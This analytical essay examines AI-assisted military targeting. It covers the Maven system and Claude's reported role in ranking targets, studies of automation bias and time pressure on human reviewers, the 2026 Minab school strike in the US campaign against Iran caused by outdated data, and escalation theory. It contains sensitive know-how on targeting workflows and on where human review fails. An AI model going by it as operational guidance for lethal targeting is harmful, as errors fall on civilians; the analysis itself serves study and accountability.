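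The greater benefit may come from making late changes to a plan. The staff locks the target list 36 hours before the first flights, and adding a target after that forces changes to aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated at having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. A quicker process exists for unexpected targets, but it relies on a few aircraft held in reserve.

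Software that reworks the whole plan in minutes would let the staff lock the list later, which would improve accuracy even if the cycle still took 72 hours. Suppose a missile launcher arrives at or leaves a site once every two days on average, and the list is correct when the staff locks it. By the formula for ageing information, the list has a 61% chance of being right about that launcher 36 hours later. Locking the list 18 hours before the first flights would raise that chance to 74%.

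### Twenty people instead of 2,000

The best-known evidence that AI can transform planning still comes from XVIII Airborne Corps exercises, in which about 20 people using Maven matched the work of 2,000 people in 2003. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the corps reached that point in 2022, after a first experiment in August 2020 that did not go especially well.

The comparison measures labour rather than time, and 20 people could take as long over each target as 2,000 did. It is also uncontrolled, because communications and ordinary computing improved in the nineteen years between the two cases, and a wartime headquarters has work that an exercise leaves out. The saving is so large that much of it is probably real, but we can't tell from the two headcounts how much is due to AI.

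Faster targeting also moves the delay to resupply. Artillery units that fire sooner run out of ammunition sooner, and they will have to wait for more unless resupply speeds up as well. The Army still plans resupply largely by voice, email and chat, and units' stock reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco conclude that the main obstacle to wider use is access to data, not software. In their example, a target requires four cruise missiles of a particular type. The software finds a squadron with two available pilots and two suitable aircraft, each able to carry two of the missiles. But the pilots need a specific qualification to use the missile, and the records of who has it are in the squadron's own files. If the system cannot read those files, someone has to ask the squadron, which delays the plan even if the software produced it quickly.

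Much of the military's information about its own forces is in spreadsheets and slides that individual units keep. Copies of these files also go out of date. If a staff moves a site from the target list to the no-strike list, a planner with an old copy may still send aircraft to bomb it. With a shared, current database, planners would not have to phone for information or rely on old copies, so the same investment would improve both speed and accuracy. The obstacles are mostly bureaucratic, since units are reluctant to hand over data that others might misread or find errors in. A Pentagon review called for better data sharing twenty years ago, and the services have since made good progress with intelligence and the locations of their own forces, but relatively little with ammunition stocks, spare parts and pilots' qualifications.

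## Human approval under time pressure

Once software can draft a plan in seconds, much of the remaining delay comes from the people who must approve it. An army can shorten that delay by telling them to decide faster, but it should first know what their approval contributes.

### What a second look can catch

A reviewer improves on a machine only by noticing its errors, which usually takes information the machine did not use. An officer who knows a unit left its barracks last week can reject the barracks as a target, but one who sees only the software's image and label has little reason to object.

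Suppose software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 of them are wrong. In 20 of the wrong cases, the software misread good evidence. In the other 80, the evidence itself was misleading because of a decoy or an old record. A reviewer with a separate source catches 80% of all the errors but mistakenly rejects 4% of the right targets. A reviewer with only the software's evidence also rejects 4% of the right targets, but catches 80% of the misreadings and none of the other errors.

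| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Right targets lost | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | 10% |
| Has a separate source | 20 | 36 | 2.3% |
| Has a separate source but approves half the targets unread | 60 | 18 | 6.4% |
| Sees only the software's evidence | 84 | 36 | 8.9% |

Without a separate source, the reviewer stops 16 wrong strikes but loses 36 correct targets. This is worthwhile only if a wrong strike is at least 2.25 times as bad as a missed target. A second officer who reads the same file would catch about three more errors, so a long chain of approvals can look thorough while adding very little.

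A reviewer under time pressure is likely to stop consulting separate sources before dropping other checks, because phoning another unit or requesting a new image takes longer than reading what is already on the screen.

### Too much trust and too little

Even a reviewer with the right information can give the machine's advice too much or too little weight. Giving it too much is called automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish errors of commission, in which people act on wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite of automation bias is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the machine is more reliable.

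During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and, in a separate incident, a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's automated systems, which are supposed to tell friendly aircraft from incoming missiles, misidentified both planes. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) describe a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. Crews were used to leaving the system on its automated settings, so they were less likely to challenge the error.

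On 3 July 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off from Bandar Abbas. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigators found that the crew had misread data from the ship's Aegis combat system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*. The crew thought the aircraft was descending at a fighter's speed, possibly to attack, when it was flying slowly and climbing in a civilian air corridor.

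Kahn and colleagues treat this as algorithm aversion, writing that the crew rejected a correct identification by Aegis. Other accounts suggest confusion more than distrust. The Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]* says that the data tapes show one transponder code throughout, while people aboard the ship reported another that they associated with Iranian F-14s. Moore County Airport's *Today in Aviation History* adds that the captain asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, after the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet. That jet was descending, so the answer he got was accurate but described the wrong aircraft. If so, the data were correct, but the system's labelling made them easy to misread.

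The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the investigators faulted one officer for not adequately verifying the information he passed to the captain. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, independently judged the aircraft non-hostile, but only seconds before the Vincennes fired.

Telling crews to trust their machines less might have saved the aircraft in 2003, but it would not have helped aboard the Vincennes, where the machine's data were better than the crew's beliefs. In both cases, the crews needed a way to compare the machine's data with their own beliefs before firing.

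### How often people follow wrong advice

Horowitz and Kahn showed pictures of aircraft to 9,000 adults in nine countries and asked whether each aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. After most answers, participants received advice from what they believed was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

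People changed 23% of their answers. With AI advice, the chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI. These figures show who was most easily swayed, though changing an answer was sometimes correct. They show little about the effect of haste, because the harder rounds both cut the time from ten seconds to seven and hid more of the aircraft.

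Kahn and colleagues ran the same test in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer against a guide, cadets switched to wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and the comparison group 9.0%. The denominators for these percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, their statistical model predicts switching rates of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

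The cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the public barely distinguished between them. An army would want its reviewers to make that distinction. But the cadets were also better at the task, getting 77% of practice answers right compared with the public's 52%. The difference remains after adjusting for this, though that doesn't prove training caused it. The two groups also took the test three years apart, and no lives depended on their answers.

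By the same analysis, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, which would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is probably inflated. The analysis covers about as many rounds as there were easier rounds with AI advice in total, so it seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues caution that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, without distrusting the machine.

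### When the machine is the better judge

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as an approving officer does. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) did the same for 420 papers on generative AI, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the numbers. Both analyses express differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation.

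| Comparison | 2024 analysis, mostly older AI | 2026 analysis, generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI against whichever was better alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI advice helps people, but on average a person and an AI together do worse than the better of the two alone. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54).

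Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same set-up for several tasks. The AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews, compared with 55% for people alone and 69% for people with AI advice. The AI was also right 73% of the time when classifying birds, but people scored 81% alone and 90% with advice. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

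This is a problem for anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. If software becomes better than officers at identifying vehicles, an officer who overrules it based on the same picture will usually make the result worse. But most of these experiments had the person and the AI make the same complete decision, whereas an approving officer may know things that the software doesn't. An average score can also hide a few catastrophic errors, so a reviewer who lowers it slightly may still be worth having if they catch those errors.

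### What a time limit does

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) varied time pressure directly. Its 316 participants played doctors who used a set of logical rules to prescribe medicines to sick aliens. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. Half the participants saw a clock with a suggested time of 60 seconds per patient. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation at once, while others saw it only after giving their own answer, which they could then change.

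| Recommendation | Score, no clock | Score, clock | Seconds, no clock | Seconds, clock | Bad advice followed, no clock | Bad advice followed, clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| Shown first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Shown after own answer | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

"Bad advice" here includes second-best medicines, which earned half a point. When the recommendation was shown first, time pressure raised the share of bad advice that people followed from 41% to 59%. Their overall score hardly fell, because they also followed the AI more often when it was right, which was most of the time. Without AI, time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 points. Time pressure therefore made the advice more valuable but its errors harder to stop. A headquarters that tracked only its average accuracy would see the benefit but not the rise in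 bad advice followed.

In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without time pressure. They followed slightly more of the bad advice under time pressure (56%, up from 51%), but the difference could have been due to chance. Once people had worked under time pressure, though, they stayed fast after it was removed. If officers do the same, a unit that rushes its approvals in a crisis may keep rushing them afterwards.

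The size of the effect varies across other studies. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in computational pathology, measured how far 28 participants moved from their own estimates towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). The average rose from 0.48 without time pressure to 0.54 with it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, found that a time limit did not lead people to accept more wrong answers from AI. They gave 485 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, which they had secretly instructed to give wrong answers on some puzzles. People who consulted it accepted 74.6% of the wrong answers without a time limit and 72.3% with a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle. These people had chosen to ask for help and already accepted most wrong answers without a limit, so haste had less room to raise the rate. The limit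 reduced how often they followed correct answers, from 80% to 67%, perhaps partly because running out of time counted as a mistake.

The experiments suggest that time pressure often makes people rely more on a machine, though the effect ranged from zero to 18 percentage points. They also show that many people accept wrong answers even without a time limit, so extra time alone won't make a reviewer careful.

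Swaroop and colleagues, and Shaw and Nave, set the machine's error rate themselves, so better models do not make these results obsolete. Newer models will probably make fewer mistakes, but reviewers may then catch a smaller share of them. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people made more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied.

### Whether review can keep pace

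In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that Western militaries cannot keep their current standard of human oversight while AI selects targets at machine speed. Summers wants them to redesign oversight, starting with allies agreeing on which judgements must stay with humans.

Whether people can keep up depends on whether the limit is the number of decisions per day or the time available for each one. Maven's reported capacity is 5,000 targets a day. The table shows how many reviewers, each working an eight-hour shift, would be needed to review that many.

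| Time per target | Hours of review a day | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 28 | 4 |
| 2 minutes | 167 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 2,500 | 313 |

One officer recalled 20-second checks for Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues think that reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably incorrect. Spending half an hour on each target would take 313 people, far fewer than the 2,000 in the targeting cell of 2003. So if an army says review can't keep pace even for a bridge or a depot that will still be there tomorrow, it has chosen not to assign enough reviewers. It would also need enough separate sources for those reviewers to do useful work, and these may be harder to find than the people.

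Extra staff cannot help when people must decide within seconds, as when a missile is approaching a ship. In such cases, people can only set the rules in advance. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to military robots more generally. A commander would state the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, as armies already do for subordinate units, but would not control each action. The proposal is based on a hypothetical scenario and has no trial to support it. It would also remove the human check on individual cases, so a robot would act on a misidentification that fell within the commander's limits.

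In *AI, Human Judgment, And Decision Reliability In High‑Tempo Military Operations*, Mackiewicz (2026) takes the opposite view and calls for mandatory human verification of lethal actions, after-action reports, and independent boards to investigate failures. By the arithmetic above, the value of mandatory verification depends on what the reviewer can see. An army could comply fully by having an officer look at the software's own evidence, and still remove only 16 errors in 100.

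Summers offers a better reason to keep people involved. In British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser says whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser says whether it would be wise. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or alienate a country whose help will be needed to reach a settlement. A policy adviser who knows this adds information that isn't in the targeting data, so the advice remains useful even if the software identifies targets perfectly.

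### Evidence for redesigned review

The West Point comparison is encouraging evidence for training, but it doesn't isolate training's effect. The case for showing reviewers the machine's uncertainty or reasoning is weaker. In their 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither confidence levels nor explanations made a significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, but they did not test whether people caught more of the AI's mistakes. A confidence display also helps only if the confidence is justified, and it was not in the Air Force's experimental targeting system.

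There is better evidence for getting the reviewer's judgement before the machine's answer can influence it. In the alien experiment, people under time pressure followed 44% of the bad advice if they answered first, compared with 59% if they saw the advice at once. Answering first took about 14 seconds longer per case. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result on 122 difficult questions, of which the AI got 76 wrong. Seeing the AI's suggestions helped people only where the AI was right, a pattern that did not appear among people who worked on parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. Both of Vaccaro and colleagues' analyses also point towards giving people and AI separate parts of a task, though the 2024 analysis had only three experiments of this kind and the 2026 result is exploratory.

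Incentives and feedback can also help people catch AI errors. Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and told them immediately whether they had been right. These participants rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and accepted slightly more of its correct ones. However, they still accepted well over half of the wrong answers. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) also found that changing people's incentives reduced their overreliance on AI. An army can't tell an officer immediately whether a strike was right, but it could mix old cases with known answers into the officer's reviews, both to give feedback and to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

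Sampling means checking a random selection thoroughly and letting the rest through with a lighter check or none. None of these experiments tested it. Suppose one in ten of 5,000 targets is wrong, and reviewers spend half an hour on each of 200 chosen at random. If they spot every error they see, they will find about 20 and can estimate the error rate to within about four percentage points. The other 480 or so wrong targets remain. A commander can therefore use sampling to decide whether to keep using a system, but it protects hardly anyone from the system's individual mistakes.

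A commander could instead give more time to the cases where an error would do most harm. Swaroop and colleagues found some support for this when they split people by how often they followed bad advice. Under time pressure, the half who followed it more often scored 55% on hard puzzles when they saw the recommendation first and 70% when they had to answer before seeing it. The other half gained little from answering first. They made this comparison after the experiment, so it needs a proper test.

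Reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take 21 reviewers if every target got two minutes, and 36 if the 250 most dangerous cases got half an hour each instead. If those 250 are the cases where the software's confidence is lowest, its high-confidence mistakes will get only two minutes each. Choosing them by a rule that doesn't depend on the software's confidence, such as distance to the nearest school or hospital, avoids this problem as long as the map is up to date.

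## High tempo and outdated data: the 2026 US campaign against Iran

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting a war that was still going on nine months later. In the US campaign, Operation Epic Fury, American forces relied on AI for targeting on a larger scale than ever before and struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The military's target database still listed one of them, a primary school in the southern city of Minab, as an Iranian military site. The school strike is the campaign's best-known error, but it is less clear that speed caused it.

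### What Maven and Claude did

The Maven Smart System fused sensor data, suggested which unit was best placed to strike a target, and drafted courses of action, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said Maven replaced eight or nine separate systems.

Claude, a language model from Anthropic, had been part of Maven since late 2024. Commanders could ask for a list of radar stations, missile batteries or senior officers, ranked by importance. After a strike, the software could go through the damage reports and draw up a new list within minutes. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic, which refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and has turned to other companies' models.

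Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Claude to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They put the tempo at more than twice that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. US forces struck about as many targets that day, but the published accounts don't show how many of those the software had suggested and how many planners had prepared before the war.

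The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the 38 days to 8 April, including over 2,000 command posts and similar sites, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. After the first day, the daily average fell to about 320, a third of the first day's total. If Maven can handle 5,000 targets a day, as Katrina Manson reports, US forces used only about 7% of that capacity on an average day of the campaign. Aircraft, crews and munitions probably limited the number of strikes, so producing targets even faster would have added little.

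Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that AI turned "processes that used to take hours and sometimes even days into seconds" and let leaders decide faster than the enemy could react. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review gave a more modest figure in a Bloomberg investigation published in September. By their account, which EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises, work on lists of proposed targets took minutes instead of hours. Neither figure covers the whole cycle, which, as Defense One points out, also includes taking a lawyer's advice and writing orders for air units.

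### How a school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood inside the same outer wall as a base of Iran's paramilitary Revolutionary Guard. The building had belonged to the base until the Iranians fenced it off and turned it into a school more than ten years ago, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and a fair amount of public information showed that the school existed, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

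An American intelligence analyst noticed the change in 2019 and recorded it in a digital tool. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, the note had no effect because the tool was not linked to the official database that staffs use to develop targets. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office had already pointed out long-standing deficiencies. Staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

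A US official similarly told the Associated Press that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the people who developed targets never learned of it. In Boyd's terms, the failure came between observing and orienting, because the military had the right observation but didn't use it.

Someone could still have caught the old entry before the war. US doctrine includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, though it is unclear whether it asked for vetting. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting for strikes on the first day of a new campaign.

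Cohen reports in CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that senior commanders approved strikes, including the one that hit the school, after bypassing warnings in critical databases that the intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said the commanders did this for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

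Bloomberg's sources said that Maven then listed the site among its recommended targets for the first day, and that some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Specialists in civilian harm did not assess the site before the strike.

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9:40 on the morning of 28 February. Teachers in Minab phoned parents to ask them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Airwars (2026), a London group that records civilian casualties, cites a teacher who was in the schoolyard when the first missile hit at around 11:16. A second hit the building less than a minute later, while many pupils were still waiting for their parents.

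### What is established and what is disputed

The evidence that US missiles hit the school is strong. According to Cohen's sources, the first two stages of the military's own damage assessment pointed to US responsibility within a week. A UN fact-finding mission concluded that two cruise missiles struck the school in a US attack. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. Cooper testified only that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. According to ProPublica, President Trump told reporters on 7 March, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it. In July he said that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces might have been to blame.

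The evidence about why it happened is weaker because most of it comes from anonymous officials. An investigator from outside Central Command submitted a report in April, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. Senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) and EconoTimes.

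Several news organisations report that the intelligence was outdated, so that claim is fairly well supported. They disagree about how old it was (seven years or nine) and about what planners thought the building was. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that the military had identified the building as a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. The claim that commanders knowingly bypassed warnings depends on CNN's sources.

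Three days after the strike, Al Jazeera's *Iran girls' school targeting likely 'deliberate'* (2026) argued that US or Israeli forces had probably targeted the school on purpose. If later reports are right, US forces did aim at the building but thought it was a military one. American officials benefit from that explanation, which is another reason the unpublished report matters. The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was the war crime of attacking a civilian object.

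The death tolls also differ.

| Source | Total deaths | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as Cohen reports it | 182 | 168 |
| Iranian state media, as Associated Press reports it | 168 | not given |
| Minab's prosecutor, April | 156, including a fetus | 120 pupils |
| Airwars | 157 to 168 | at least 123 |
| UN mission | 157 | 123 |

The counts based on identifying individual victims are close to each other. The figure of 182 may come from mistaking the earlier total of 168 for the number of children.

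Accounts of AI's role have changed. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the strike and that human error probably had. Six months later, Bloomberg's sources said Maven had played a part. Both accounts can be true, because people left the entry out of date, the software passed it on as a recommendation, and people approved it. It is unknown whether those who approved it would have examined the entry more closely if a colleague had proposed it.

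### Did speed cause the error?

*The Hour That Worked*, a guest commentary published by RUSI, a British defence think tank, blames the tempo, arguing that compressing the targeting cycle to seconds removed the time when someone would have checked whether the data was current. Defense One similarly argues that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions.

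The history of the Minab entry only partly fits this argument. The analyst's note had no effect for years before the campaign, and staff who reviewed the building in peacetime left the entry unchanged. As in the stopping problem, more time with the same faulty source would not have helped.

CNN's account also casts doubt on the idea that no one had a chance to ask about the data's age. If the databases carried warnings, the question had already come up, and commanders chose to go ahead.

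The building was not an urgent target either. It could not be moved, as a missile launcher can, and the United States chose when to start the war. Checking 1,000 first-day targets for half an hour each would take 500 hours, or just over six working days for ten people. Commanders could also have left the doubtful sites until later. Human Rights Watch (2026) reviewed about 40 publicly available satellite images of the area from the past 25 years and published its analysis within a week of the strike. The check was feasible, although the researchers knew where to look and a staff with 1,000 targets does not.

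Speed could still have contributed through the demand for targets. A commander who wants 1,000 targets on the first day has more reason to accept a doubtful entry than one who wants 200. The problem there is how many targets are needed per day, more than how quickly each one is processed. If one entry in a thousand is badly out of date, a force that strikes 13,000 targets without checking the entries will hit about 13 wrong sites, whether it takes a month or a year.

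Staff cuts are another possible explanation. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes safeguards that US forces had added in recent years, including multiple intelligence sources and teams that advise on the civilian surroundings of a target. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then sharply cut the staff of the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, an office Congress had ordered in 2022. Wes Bryant, a former branch chief there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the center's work on updating the no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and other protected sites. People at the Pentagon already knew the lists were out of date, he said.

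Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

A shortage of targeting specialists would cause errors at any tempo, though it does more damage when the target list is long. On the current evidence, the rush for targets probably led commanders to skip checks they had time to make. The Pentagon could test this by publishing how many first-day targets carried an old-data warning, how many of those were checked, and when the Minab site was added to the list.

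### A strike that planners checked in advance

RUSI's commentary contrasts Epic Fury with Operation Midnight Hammer, the US attack on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Seven B-2 bombers flew east from Missouri to Iran while others flew west over the Pacific as a decoy. In about 25 minutes, US forces dropped 14 bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and Natanz, while a submarine launched cruise missiles at Isfahan. Planners had spent years deciding which weapon to use and how many each site needed, and had tested the bomb in repeated drops, so the crews were carrying out choices that others had already made and checked.

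Midnight Hammer's planners therefore took their time while Iran could not see what they were doing, and the bombers moved quickly once Iran could have reacted.

The comparison has limits, some of which the commentary acknowledges. A few fixed sites that intelligence services had watched for years are much easier to check than a list of more than 1,000 targets. We also can't learn much about the method from an error-free attack on so few sites. If one target in a hundred were badly wrong, an attack on three sites would still have a 97% chance of including no such error, while an attack on 1,000 targets would include about ten.

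No military can plan every operation years ahead, and outdated or mistaken information caused wrong strikes long before AI. In 1999, for example, US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. Removing AI would therefore not prevent this kind of error. The commentary's answer is that every operation, whatever its tempo, needs a point at which someone must confirm that the data is current. This is good advice, and for buildings the check should rarely take much time.

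Careful targeting did not guarantee an accurate assessment of the results. Trump said the 2025 strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capability. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) found that they had not, and its director later lost his job.

### AI as a checker

After the Minab school strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), summarising Bloomberg's reporting. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian or military. The military also uses more public information about civilian activity near targets and has strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike.

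Software could greatly reduce the time this checking takes. Suppose 13 of 13,000 targets have become civilian sites, and a program compares every target with public maps and recent images. If it detects 90% of the changed sites and wrongly flags 5% of the others, it will flag about 12 of the 13 along with roughly 650 valid targets. Reviewing each flagged target for half an hour would take about 330 hours, or roughly one full-time reviewer over 38 days. Checking all 13,000 by hand at the same rate would take about 21 reviewers over the same period.

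In that example, 98% of the flags would be false alarms. Commanders may get used to bypassing them, as they reportedly did with the warnings about old data, so the flags will help only if someone has to resolve each one before the strike. Maven also cannot correct the authoritative databases, so an outdated entry can mislead the next staff that uses it. The Yeshiva World gives no figures on how many errors the new checks catch.

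The checking software needs testing too. Under its AI strategy, the Pentagon must adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release, but Kane and Chaudhry argue that its capacity to evaluate them has not kept up. A poor checker could make matters worse if officers took the lack of a warning as confirmation.

Learning from the strike was also slow. After a notable strike, the military almost always conducts a third stage of damage assessment, in which analysts review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources said nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped other commanders avoid mistakes. One source said leaders did not want a repeat of the DIA's assessment of the nuclear strikes. A US official replied that the independent investigation replaced the third stage, and that the delay reflected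 failures going back years.

The changes to Maven show that the military learned some lessons from Minab. But although Central Command could draw up a new target list in minutes, after four months it still lacked a full intelligence review of its worst known error. By contrast, after a US drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

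### What the tempo achieved

In its commanders' terms, the campaign went well at first. US forces soon controlled the air over Iran, and the opening attack killed the supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Officials credited Maven's rapid retargeting with disabling Iranian forces faster than they could recover. Just Security's *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an August analysis otherwise critical of the campaign, agrees that the opening phase "clearly unfolded inside Iran's OODA loop".

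But that advantage soon faded. US Air Force doctrine treats tempo as a way to create an opening that other forces then use. In 2003, early strikes on Iraq's leadership and security forces made the Republican Guard easier to attack, and coalition forces were ready to exploit the disruption. In 2026, no follow-on operation was ready. The campaign later settled into bursts of strikes separated by pauses, which gave Iran time to adapt.

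| Area | What the strikes did | Situation months later |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Killed Khamenei | His son, who is considered at least as hardline, leads Iran |
| Missile and naval forces | Destroyed a substantial part | Iran was still striking US forces in the region in November |
| Strait of Hormuz, open before the war | Hit ships, launchers and surveillance sites | Effectively closed in November |
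| Nuclear programme | Could not show what had happened to the uranium | Much of the enriched uranium was unaccounted for in August |

The number of targets destroyed was a poor guide to progress in the strait. Iran needs only a credible threat to keep ships away, so a tanker captain who faces ten launchers instead of a hundred may still stay in port. Iran can also replace mines, small boats and shore-launched missiles fairly quickly.

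Acting fast may even have made it harder to end the war. Just Security argues that killing Khamenei on the opening day used up the campaign's greatest leverage before any bargaining began, and that it gave Iran's leaders a reason to endure the bombing by signalling that the regime's survival was at stake. Errors can also slow a campaign. In 1991 US aircraft killed hundreds of civilians when they bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, and this significantly hampered strikes near the city centre for the rest of that war.

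Steven Feldstein, a former US official at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told Newsweek that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory" (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). He said the targeting systems mainly produce as many high-value targets as possible and don't address whether more strikes will bring success.

Defenders of the technology can fairly answer that it was never meant to do this. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems largely performed as programmed. We cannot know how a slower campaign would have gone, but a slower opening might have left Iran with more missiles and air defences and led to more American deaths. The US government's aims also shifted between destroying weapons, changing the regime and reopening the strait, which would have hampered a campaign at any speed. According to Just Security, US military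 leaders had anticipated that Iran might close the strait, but political leaders rejected the premise.

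## When both sides speed up: escalation

The United States could bomb Iran at high tempo without fearing comparable destruction at home. Against another nuclear power, the same tempo would endanger both sides. Boyd advised acting so quickly that an adversary grows confused and over-reacts, but a nuclear power that did so could kill millions of people. If each side speeds up to avoid being slower than the other, neither gains an advantage and both have less time to notice mistakes.

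### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

Schelling published his analysis of this problem in 1958. The version in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980) opens with a householder who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, and so shoot first. The householder knows this, so he has a reason to fire even sooner.

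To see whether rational players could really fall into this trap, Schelling gives peace a value of 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h to the attacker and −h to the victim, and if both attack at once, each gets 0. When h is below 1, both sides prefer peace even to a successful attack. But each side also has some chance, P, of attacking anyway, because its leaders are irrational or someone launches by mistake. The other side can then compare its two choices:

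- attacking is worth (1 − P)h
- holding back is worth (1 − P) − Ph

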